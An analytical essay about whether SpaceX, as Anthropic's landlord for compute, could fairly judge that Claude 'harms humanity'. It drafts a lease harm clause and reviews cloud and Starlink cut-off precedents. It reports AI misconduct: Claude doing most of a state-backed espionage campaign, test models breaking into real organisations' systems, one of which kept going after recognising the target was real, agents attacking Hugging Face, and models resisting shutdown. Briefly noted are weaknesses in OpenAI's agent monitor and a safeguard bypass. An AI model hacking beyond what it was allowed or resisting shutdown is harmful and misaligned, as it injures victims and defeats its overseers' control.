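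OpenAI keeps much more control than Anthropic does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can often approve individual members of an assessment team and choose which employees they talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. Neither Mother Jones nor ITPro mentions who pays the assessors.

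Musk and Amodei have both accepted outside checks in principle. On 29 September they and four other technology executives signed the White House accord on "super intelligence", which commits each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, and the committee is supposed to make sure any problems are fixed. The accord doesn't create a government auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, presumably pays it, and decides how much it sees.

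The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted. All three companies supply Anthropic.

None of these auditors or evaluators can order a developer to do anything. A lease could give one of them that power over Anthropic, because both sides would have signed it.

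### A harm clause for the Colossus lease

The reclaim statement could be turned into a workable clause along these lines. The deadlines and numbers are only illustrations.

1. SpaceX may bring a case if Claude, running on SpaceX's machines, has given serious help to someone making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, has broken into other people's computers and caused major damage, or has taken part in an attack meant to kill. SpaceX must first warn Anthropic and allow it 48 hours to stop the harm. A third similar incident within a year counts even if Anthropic stopped it in time. The companies review this list every year.
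2. SpaceX gives its evidence to Anthropic and to a panel. Anthropic gives the panel the logs, test results and customer records that bear on the accusation, and technical evaluators chosen by the panel examine them. SpaceX sees a summary without trade secrets or customers' names.
3. The panel has three members. Each company names one when it signs the lease, and those two choose the chair. Nobody may serve who has worked for either company or owns shares in it. The panel hears both sides, and any customers who would lose service, and publishes its reasons within 21 days.
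4. If people are in immediate danger, SpaceX may skip the 48 hours and call the panel member on duty, who must answer within four hours. That member can order Anthropic to close an account or turn off a model. If Anthropic disobeys, or the member doesn't answer in time, SpaceX may suspend the machines involved for up to 72 hours. Only the full panel can extend this.
5. If the panel finds a breach, it orders the least disruptive measure that will stop the harm. It may let SpaceX end the lease only if Anthropic disobeys an order or nothing less would work.
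6. If the lease ends this way, SpaceX keeps all unaffected work running for 180 days while Anthropic moves it elsewhere, and Anthropic keeps paying. The dangerous model stays off.
7. Either company may appeal within 14 days to three new arbitrators, whose decision is final. The panel's orders stay in force in the meantime. SpaceX may not give ordinary notice to leave while a case is open, or for six months after losing one.

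Suppose a hospital calls SpaceX at ten on a Friday night because Claude is breaking into its network. SpaceX calls the panel member on duty. Anthropic traces the intrusion to one customer, and by two in the morning the panel member has ordered Anthropic to close the account. Anthropic obeys, and its other customers are unaffected. SpaceX can take the matter further only if this was the third such incident in a year.

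Suppose no customer had asked Claude to do it. The member on duty would order Anthropic to turn off that model, and Anthropic could keep serving its older ones, as it did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. SpaceX would suspend its own machines only if Anthropic refused.

The second item goes beyond METR's current access, which doesn't include customer data. If a customer is using Claude to break into hospitals, the evidence will be in that customer's records.

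Without the last sentence of the clause, SpaceX could lose its case before the panel and then leave anyway on 90 days' notice. It may not want to give up that option. A milder version would let SpaceX give notice during those months but require 180 days' notice instead of 90.

SpaceX would give up something of value and might refuse the whole clause. But it would gain protection against the suspicion that a shutdown was really about Grok. The panel's finding would bind only the two companies, but Amazon would have much more reason to take it seriously than a post by Musk.

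### Emergencies, fees and six evaluators

Opponents of independent panels can object that people may die during legal proceedings. The Accord's arbitrations would support them, but when its inspector found a severe and imminent danger, he had to warn the factory's managers and workers at once, without waiting for arbitrators. The member on duty has a similar role in the lease. Four hours is still a long time if a model is attacking a power grid, but SpaceX would spend some of that time checking the report anyway, and Anthropic could act as soon as it heard.

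SpaceX could also call every disagreement an emergency. The clause might make it compensate Anthropic for lost capacity if it had no reasonable grounds, but not if it made an honest mistake, because that would discourage it from declaring emergencies at all. Anthropic could hardly object to emergency powers in principle, because, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, it has circulated a draft bill that would let the government intervene in narrowly defined cases of imminent high risk.

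The 21 days for a full decision may be too short for a hard case. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers got two days on site at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six days. Mother Jones reported that they had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Three weeks might be enough to establish whether Claude broke into a particular hospital but would not be enough to establish whether Claude harms humanity, which is another reason to name specific harms.

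Financial independence is easier to secure. An auditor that depends on one company for its income has a reason to please it. California's law bans fees tied to the result, but this only partly solves the problem, because the auditor may still want to be hired next year. Under the lease, both companies could pay equal shares into a fund that neither can withhold. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, so 0.1 per cent of those payments would provide about $37 million a year. Panel members could serve a single fixed term, so that none is hoping for reappointment.

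Friendships between evaluators and company staff are harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. The lease would prevent this with the panel, because Anthropic couldn't dismiss the panel without SpaceX's consent. Each company would also have good reason to object if the panel hired the other's friends as evaluators.

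There may be too few qualified people, but a panel has to examine only one accusation, and small teams can do useful work on a narrow question. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. The security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he is probably right about a whole company.

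The same few evaluators work for nearly every AI developer, though. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule against evaluators with ties to any competitor might exclude most of the people who could do the job. It would be better to apply the strictest independence rules only to the three panel members, who don't need to be AI researchers. A retired judge could chair the panel and question evaluators from METR about both their ties and their findings, as judges do with expert witnesses.

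## Whether a compute owner can recognise harm and judge it fairly

A retired judge chairing a panel would soon ask what "harm humanity" means, and SpaceX would have to answer the same question if it judged Claude without a panel. Musk never defined harm, said how much of it would be too much, or explained what would count as proof.

### Two cases to try the wording on

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, that a compute owner might have called harmful. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was trying to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work,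 while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and closed accounts as it found them.

The other event, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, involved no malicious user. Three of its models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test machines online. The break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. That model kept attacking after it recognised that its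 target was real. Another considered the possibility but wrongly dismissed it, and the newest of the three stopped its attack.

The espionage took place months before SpaceX first leased anything to Anthropic, and the earliest breaches happened in April, a month before the lease. Anthropic hasn't named the owner of the hardware that ran the models in the tests. But Musk's wording covers a developer's AI wherever it runs, so we can test that wording against both events.

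### Whose actions, and harm to whom

In Musk's sentence, the developer's AI "engages in actions". Read literally, this covers what a model does by itself but not what people do with it. The July breaches come close to a model acting by itself, since nobody had chosen those three organisations as targets. But Anthropic had told the models to break into something, and it considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' own values.

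The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents puts the emphasis on the models. Its entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the unauthorised access directly to a malfunction of the models, which it traces to the misconfigured tests. AI software wrote the entry and it isn't the OECD's official view, but SpaceX could defend either description.

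The espionage is harder to classify. People picked the victims, but the model did most of the hacking, which is more than an ordinary tool does. If users' acts count as the model's, the espionage clearly qualifies, but so would a serious crime by any of Claude's users, however hard Anthropic had tried to prevent it.

"Humanity" might mean some people or the whole human race. Both events harmed somebody, but neither harmed the whole human race as a nuclear war would. If the condition requires harm on that scale, it is nearly useless to a compute owner, because the damage would be done before the owner could act. If harm to anyone is enough, Claude probably meets the condition every day, because a product with so many users will give somebody bad advice.

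Musk may have meant harm that outweighs the good a model does. He had said he wanted AI to be good for humanity, which sounds like an overall judgment. Anthropic makes a similar argument about the espionage, saying that the abilities the spies misused also help defenders and that its own investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence. On this reading, Anthropic would not lose its machines over either event. But nobody knows how to add up the good and harm done by a model with hundreds of thousands of business customers, and a developer could use such a sum to argue that a great deal of useful software outweighs a massacre.

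If a risk of harm is enough for SpaceX to take its machines back, it could have done so on the first day. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns of models that resist being shut down. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, so the admission proves little about Claude in particular. A condition that requires only a risk of harm would also apply to every other frontier developer, including SpaceX.

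The word "engages" suggests ongoing harm. Anthropic closed the spies' accounts before telling the public about them, and it stopped all its hacking tests on the day it saw signs of the breaches. If only ongoing harm counts, SpaceX would have had no grounds to act by the time it heard of either event.

### Numbers and lists

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the kinds of conduct the law covers, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escape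 from the control of the developer or user.

The bill that became New York's RAISE Act required a closer link, in that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The difference matters for rare disasters, because a one-in-a-hundred chance that a model will help somebody release a deadly virus is foreseeable, and most people would call it material, but it isn't probable.

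Judging by the harm Anthropic reported, neither event came close to California's thresholds. But the July breaches resemble one of the kinds of conduct listed in the definition, because no person directed the models towards those victims. A regulator might therefore treat them as evidence of a catastrophic risk even though they were not a catastrophe. In California, that would affect what a developer has to disclose. SB 53 grew out of a working group's recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. A compute owner that borrowed the definition would be using it for something much more drastic than requiring disclosure.

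Cloud providers' acceptable-use policies, by contrast, usually forbid specific conduct, such as breaking into other people's computers, regardless of how much damage it does. Such a rule would cover both events, though it might not cover the July breaches if it applied only to what a customer does knowingly. It is much easier to apply than "harm humanity", but it can treat a trivial violation the same as a grave one, so the provider still has to decide which violations deserve a response.

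| Reading of the condition | Espionage, 2025 | Test breaches, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the model does without human direction | Doubtful | Probably met |
| What outside users do with the model | Met | Not met |
| Any harm to anyone | Met | Met |
| Harm greater than the model's benefits | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| Harm to humanity as a whole | Not met | Not met |
| A risk of great harm | Met | Met |
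| Harm still going on when the owner hears of it | Not met | Not met |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Not met | Not met |
| Any break-in to someone else's computers | Met | Met, unless the rule requires knowledge |

Musk's words could reasonably be read as referring to harm to "humanity as a whole" or to "any harm", so an owner could choose the first reading to keep Anthropic as a tenant or the second to get rid of it.

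SpaceX would also have trouble proving harm. Nearly everything the public knows about the two events comes from Anthropic, which found the breaches by searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. If SpaceX could end a lease based on reports like these, Anthropic would have a reason to search less thoroughly or publish less of what it found.

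In May, Musk expressed confidence in Claude so long as Anthropic engaged in "critical self-examination", Morningstar reported. Going through 141,006 test runs and publishing the embarrassing ones is a very good example of this. The July disclosure could therefore count against Anthropic under the reclaim statement but in its favour under this remark, which Musk made the same week as that statement.

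### What SpaceX did after the breaches

Nobody has reported SpaceX invoking or mentioning the condition in response to the July disclosure. Musk's promise not to cut Anthropic off in a harmful way came three weeks earlier, so it can't have been a judgment on the breaches. In the same post, which the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* quotes in full, he wrote that no company had released a model as good as "Mythos/Fable", and Mythos 5 turned out to be one of the three models involved in the breaches.

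His reported remarks since then have been about other things. In November he discussed what would happen to the rent if compute became cheap. When someone on X suggested that Anthropic might build the superintelligence it fears, he answered that the most entertaining outcome is the most likely, "especially if ironic", according to IBTimes UK. SpaceX and Anthropic kept signing agreements and amendments until October, IBTimes UK reported, so SpaceX went on expanding its business with Anthropic after the breaches were public.

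SpaceX may reasonably have thought the breaches were too small to matter. The contract may also have had no such condition, or SpaceX may not have wanted to lose its largest customer. Because it never announced a procedure for judging harm, outsiders can't tell whether it considered the question.

### What the owner of the machines can see

A compute owner knows a good deal about how its customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues sort this information partly by how easily a customer could falsify it. A customer can give a false name or address but can hardly misstate which machines it rents or for how long, because the provider bills for them. Power consumption and the traffic between machines are harder to falsify than a name but easier than rental details. Some providers also record how busy each chip and its memory are.

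These measurements show the general kind of work. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the outside world. Serving a model involves steady traffic with users, and the amount of computation roughly indicates how many copies are running and how fast. In some experiments, software could tell kinds of heavy computing apart using only the power draw.

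The owner can't tell from any of this what Claude is doing for a user. If one user asks Claude to fix a payroll program and another asks it to find a way into a bank's computer systems, each request arrives as encrypted text, occupies some chips and produces more encrypted text. When Claude is working through a tool on the user's computer, the commands run there, and any attack on the bank starts there. At its peak, the espionage campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second, but that wouldn't noticeably change the electricity use of a data centre with 220,000 GPUs.

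Encryption normally protects text in transit and in storage. During computation, however, the text usually has to sit unencrypted in the machine's memory, where someone who controls the machine might be able to copy it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area for the customer's code and data, which the machine's owner can't read.

Privacy terms can forbid a compute owner from inspecting customers' data even when it is technically able to. A hospital that gives Claude its patients' records would be alarmed to learn that the compute owner was reading them. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically can't, by design, keep or inspect a customer's code and data. No public document shows which of these protections apply at Colossus.

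Confidential computing might eventually help an owner a little. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use it to prove one fact about its work, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. SpaceX could ask for such proof in a lease, but proof that Anthropic ran a test wouldn't reveal that a user was lying about why he wanted to get into a bank's network.

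Even complete access might not have been enough to recognise the harm in either case. The spies deceived Claude by splitting the work into pieces that looked harmless and claiming to be testing defences, and a SpaceX employee reading the same messages might also have been fooled. In the July case, Anthropic and the partner that ran the test environment could have read the records of every run, but neither noticed the first breaches for about three months.

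An owner would usually learn of harm from the developer, the police, a victim or the press. Owning the machines gave SpaceX no special knowledge of what Claude had done in the July breaches. It could have read about them on the same day as everyone else, in the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Relying on others for this information doesn't disqualify SpaceX from acting, since a landlord may also evict a tenant over something the police discovered.

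Letting the owner see more of how the model is used would create a different problem when the owner is a competitor. Punto Informatico's *Elon Musk elogia la rivale Anthropic, perché?* points out that SpaceX already learns more about how Anthropic operates than most competitors could. It also raises the possibility of distillation, which is training a model on the output of someone else's model. Musk acknowledged in court during his case against OpenAI that AI companies generally do this to one another. If SpaceX could read Claude's conversations to look for harm, it could also use them to improve Grok. The article presumes that Anthropic and Google think their safeguards are adequate, but those safeguards would be just as effective at keeping SpaceX from seeing a crime.

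### A competitor that collects the rent

Anthropic has good reason to doubt that Musk would judge it fairly. He called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, and also accused the company of stealing training data "at massive scale" and of hating Western civilisation. In March he asked whether any company was more hypocritical than Anthropic. By May he was impressed, and in July he called Anthropic the leader in AI.

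Musk said he changed his mind because he had met the staff and liked them. But his February complaint was about Claude's answers, and he didn't claim in May to have tested whether those had improved. A week of meetings may be a reasonable way to choose a business partner, but it is a poor way to find out what a model does when a spy gives it instructions. Musk's general view of AI has also shifted, according to Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business. Roytburg reports that Moore remembers Musk as one of the loudest voices warning that AI threatened the human race, whereas Musk now predicts a world of abundance.

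SpaceX has more to gain financially from keeping Anthropic as a customer than from favouring Grok. Anthropic reportedly supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting compute to the two companies. Grok is a much smaller business. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated in May that it brought in less than $1 billion a year. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic should pay that much about every ten days. Grok would need to gain a great many customers to make up for the lost rent.

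This comparison depends on the machines standing idle, but they might not. When the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested using the exit to raise the rent, he was imagining a shortage in which SpaceX could ask two or three times the current price, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said in October that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. When compute is that valuable, SpaceX could profit from a finding that Claude had harmed humanity, because it might free the machines sooner than the notice period would allow. If compute became plentiful, the same finding would lose SpaceX a tenant it couldn't easily replace.

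The direction of SpaceX's bias therefore depends partly on the price of compute. SpaceX could forgive conduct by Claude during a glut that it would find intolerable during a shortage. The two conflicts of interest don't cancel out, because nothing ensures they are equally strong when SpaceX has to decide.

### Whether Grok would face the same test

One way to check whether Musk judges harm fairly is to look at how he treats his own company's model. He addressed the reclaim statement to companies that rent compute from SpaceX, so it doesn't apply to Grok, which SpaceX trains and runs itself. He has announced no equivalent condition under which SpaceX would take machines away from Grok.

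According to Punto Informatico, he once publicly compared Grok with an older version of Anthropic's Opus model when a newer one was available. Many companies flatter their products this way, and it isn't a moral failing, but it is a reason not to let him compare the two models' harms without supervision.

Regulators' findings on Grok would provide a better test, since neither SpaceX nor Anthropic writes them. If a regulator found that Grok had injured people or broken the law, SpaceX could be asked whether it would take Colossus 1 back if Claude had done the same. If it would, it ought to restrict Grok as well. If it wouldn't, such conduct doesn't count as harm to humanity, and SpaceX couldn't later use it against Anthropic. The comparison should also account for how each developer responded, because a company that finds and fixes a fault is in a better position than one that denies it.

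SpaceX could state now whether three unintended break-ins during a test, like those in July, would be grounds for switching off its own model, Grok. Its answer would be more credible before such an accident than after one.

### What an interested judge's verdict is worth

A defender of SpaceX can reply that a judge with a stake in the outcome may still be right. A competitor knows how models fail and has a strong reason to look for faults. In June, when another company reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic called the weakness minor but didn't deny that it existed. Officials could test the claim without knowing the other company's motives.

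The reply is correct about evidence. Records that show Claude breaking into a hospital are just as damning if the Grok team found them. The reply is much less persuasive when SpaceX offers its conclusion without the evidence.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspicious incidents involve serious harm. A fair and competent owner recognises 90 of the serious ones and wrongly condemns 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so two thirds of its 135 findings of harm are correct. An owner that wants to hurt a competitor recognises the same 90 but also condemns half of the harmless incidents, so only one in six of its 540 findings is correct. An outsider who hears "SpaceX has found harm" should believe it far less readily in the second case.

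An owner that wants to keep its rent makes the opposite mistake. Suppose it condemns 30 of the serious incidents and none of the harmless ones. Its accusations are all true, but 70 of the 970 incidents it says nothing about are also serious. The chance that an incident was serious was 10 per cent before the owner decided, and is still about 7 per cent if the owner stays silent about it. With the fair owner, it would have fallen to about 1 per cent. SpaceX's silence since July is therefore weak evidence that the breaches were harmless.

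## What cloud and satellite companies did when they judged their customers

SpaceX hasn't acted on any judgment about Claude, but since 2010 it and other suppliers have judged websites, armies and software companies and refused or cut off service to them. In each case, it matters who pressed for the decision, which rule the supplier cited, how much notice it gave, who reviewed the decision, and what happened afterwards to the customer and the conduct people had complained about.

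### A senator's questions about WikiLeaks

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing secret American diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its site with junk traffic, and WikiLeaks moved to servers rented from Amazon. On 30 November, staff working for Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, questioned Amazon about WikiLeaks. They also called on other hosting companies to boycott it, according to Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. The next day WikiLeaks announced that Amazon had "ousted" it.

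Amazon didn't give its reasons until Thursday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon says it dumped WikiLeaks because it put innocent people in jeopardy* (2010). It denied acting because of a government inquiry or the attacks, which it said it had fended off. Amazon said in a statement, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), that it doesn't screen customers in advance but requires them to follow its terms, and that WikiLeaks was breaking several of them. Its main complaints were that WikiLeaks had no rights to the documents and that publishing them endangered people. WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying, according to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010), and Lieberman claimed the credit.

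Amazon's terms had not changed since WikiLeaks arrived, but Amazon enforced them the day after Lieberman's staff questioned the company. The timing doesn't prove that Lieberman caused the decision. No court reviewed it. WikiLeaks went back to servers in Europe and kept publishing the cables, so Amazon's decision protected no one the cables endangered.

### Parler in court

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, removed as few posts as it could. It had rented its servers from Amazon since 2018. Late in 2020 Amazon received reports of posts that encouraged violence, and it says it repeatedly raised them with Parler. Parler gives a different account of the conversations and says Amazon seemed keen to expand the relationship.

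On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Three days later Amazon emailed Parler that it had no effective way of complying with Amazon's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Amazon suspended the account just before midnight the following day, as it had warned. Parler admitted that it had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, and blamed the backlog on a rush of new users.

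Parler sued on 11 January and asked Judge Barbara Rothstein to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. She refused ten days later. Her reasons are in the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021).

Parler relied on a clause that let either side end the contract if the other committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days. But the next clause let Amazon terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend the account, which it had whenever it determined that Parler was in breach. So Parler would get the 30 days only if Amazon chose not to terminate immediately. The acceptable-use policy was also broad, banning content that was "otherwise objectionable", but Parler never denied that some of its users' posts broke it.

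Parler also claimed that Amazon had cut it off to help Twitter, where users had posted similar things. Judge Rothstein found no evidence that the two companies had agreed to this. Amazon had signed a contract to host Twitter's feed but hadn't started, so it had no Twitter posts to take down. A third claim, that Amazon had improperly interfered with Parler's business, failed for much the same reasons. The First Amendment didn't apply, because it restrains only governments.

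Parler warned that it faced "extinction". Rothstein accepted that such an injury might be irreparable but did not decide whether it was, and she noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of the harm. She was firmer that the public interest did not favour making Amazon host violent posts two weeks after a deadly riot.

Her ruling was preliminary and didn't dismiss Parler's claims, but it suggests how a similar dispute over compute might go. If SpaceX's contracts contain clauses like Amazon's, a judge would probably ask whether Anthropic had broken the policy, not whether a shutdown was wise or proportionate. Anthropic would be in a stronger position than Parler if it could credibly deny the breach, but in a weak one if people had just died.

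For a while Parler had only a bare-bones page that relied on a Russian-owned service, Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle*, reported. It relaunched with another host in February. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, measured what its users did in the meantime, using panels of Americans who let the Nielsen Company track their browsing for pay. They compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, but hardly any Parler. The effect of the shutdown is the difference between the two groups' changes:

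effect = (Parler users' activity after − before) − (other users' activity after − before)

On desktop computers, the shutdown cut the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day by 7.4 percentage points, but raised the chance of a visit to another fringe network by 10.9 points. On phones, the chance of visiting Parler fell by 17.6 points and the chance of visiting another fringe network rose by 15.9. Across all fringe networks, including Parler, the researchers found no significant change.

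Parler itself may have improved after it tightened its rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users' posts became less toxic, though they linked to more questionable websites. The study doesn't cover what people posted after moving to other platforms. Amazon also can't take all the credit, because Parler told the court it was already working on better moderation when Amazon shut off its servers.

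### Cloudflare's three exceptions

Cloudflare had more doubts about its power than Amazon did. For most customers it only filters out DDoS attacks, and the website runs on someone else's servers. But attackers can easily knock an unpopular site offline once Cloudflare stops filtering.

In August 2017 Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that GoDaddy and Google had just refused to serve. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to get out of the way so that they could attack the site. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had acted because the people behind the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared their views. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, he cited a contract term that let Cloudflare drop anyone at its "sole discretion".

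He told his staff more bluntly in an email that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick the site off the internet, and that "No one should have that power," according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also warned that people would soon use the same tactic against groups with better causes, Fortune (2017) reported.

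Prince argued in a public post that the issue was due process more than free speech. Countries disagree about which speech to allow, but nearly all accept that people should know the rules in advance and that decisions should be public and not arbitrary. His own decision was public, but it was arbitrary, and no customer could have guessed beforehand that claiming Cloudflare as an ally was an offence.

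The second site was 8chan, an almost unmoderated forum. In August 2019 a gunman fatally shot 23 people in El Paso, Texas, apparently after posting a screed there. Prince announced in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that service would end at midnight the same day. He conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law, and gave a new standard: Cloudflare would drop platforms that had directly inspired tragedies and were "lawless by design". He didn't expect this to achieve much, and wrote that Cloudflare had solved its own problem but not the internet's. The Daily Stormer had quickly returned with a competitor's help and boasted of more readers than ever.

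By 2022 Cloudflare thought its first two cut-offs might have been mistakes. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak compared security services to a telephone line, which the phone company doesn't disconnect because a customer says awful things. They concluded that Cloudflare should not have the power to withdraw such services over content. Authoritarian governments had often quoted Cloudflare's justifications for the cut-offs when they wanted it to drop human rights groups.

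Cloudflare published this policy on 31 August 2022, during an online campaign to make it drop a third site, Kiwi Farms. Members of the forum stalked and harassed people, and some of its targets had killed themselves. The campaign was started by Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian trans activist and streamer. That month a member had sent armed police to her home by falsely reporting that she had committed murders. Cloudflare dropped the forum three days after publishing the policy.

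Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms because of "an unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life", according to its post *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022). It said that threats on the forum had escalated over the previous 48 hours and that the police forces it had alerted in several countries were moving too slowly. Cloudflare denied acting directly because of the campaign and said its policy hadn't changed. It wanted a quick decision from legal authorities, but there was no way to get one in an emergency, so it decided alone. According to Initial Charge (2022), Kiwi Farms complained that Cloudflare had sent only a vague suspension notice, without any discussion, and that no police force had contacted the site.

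Cloudflare had a much better reason this time than in 2017, and it went to the police first. But it still decided without hearing the customer's side, and it relied on an exception that wasn't in the policy it had published three days earlier.

The effect on Kiwi Farms is unusually well documented because researchers at Cambridge had been collecting its posts for years. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found in *No Easy Way Out* that visits doubled the day after Cloudflare's decision, as news of it spread. A Russian competitor took over protecting the forum but withdrew within two days. Other suppliers also withdrew, including some of the roughly 15 networks that carry the world's long-distance internet traffic. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another in October, then came back. By the end of the year, its posts, active users and traffic had all fallen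 by about half. About 87 per cent of the casual users had left, but half the core members remained.

*Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) describes how the owner of Kiwi Farms then learned to manage without Cloudflare by building his own filter against attacks and spreading his servers over several countries. When a fault at Cloudflare took X and ChatGPT offline in November 2025, Kiwi Farms stayed up.

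Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* made the best case for cutting off Kiwi Farms, just before Cloudflare changed its mind. It pointed out that few companies can protect a hated website, and that earlier cut-offs had pushed the Daily Stormer and 8chan out of the mainstream. The Cambridge figures partly support this. Fewer people now use Kiwi Farms, which helps its targets, though the members most likely to harass them were also the most likely to stay.

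The amount of notice a company gave made a large difference. In 2021, after an earlier suicide, the company that registered the forum's web address dropped it with 14 days' warning. The owner found a replacement, and the forum lost nothing. A long notice period is fair to the customer, but it also lets the harmful conduct continue uninterrupted.

SpaceX runs Claude on its own machines, so it is more like the smaller part of Cloudflare's business, which hosts customers' content. Cloudflare reserves the right to remove harmful material it hosts, but tries to act as narrowly as it can. Prince and Starzak give the example of a shopping platform with millions of customers, which Cloudflare wouldn't automatically drop because one of them broke the rules. A compute owner that followed this example would leave Claude running and ask Anthropic to close the rule-breaking customer's account.

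### Starlink near Crimea

Musk has faced a decision of this kind. SpaceX sent terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to depend on them. That September, Ukraine sent unmanned boats full of explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their Starlink connection and the attack failed.

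In September 2023, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk claimed that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said he had received an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol and had refused because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had declined to extend it.

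Both men agree that Musk refused a request for more service because of how the customer planned to use it. The first report, that he cut off a customer in the middle of an attack, was therefore wrong about this episode. Nobody outside SpaceX reviewed the refusal, though Musk later said he would have obeyed an order from the US president. Ukraine still attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones the following month.

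Two other reports concern service that Ukraine already had. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine using Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. There is little reason to doubt this, since it comes from the company itself. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and it remains disputed.

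Musk refused in Crimea because of the argument from complicity, years before he applied something like it to AI. He may have been right that the attack would have led to a wider war. But he made a military judgment for a country fighting for its survival, and Ukraine had no one to appeal to at SpaceX except him.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

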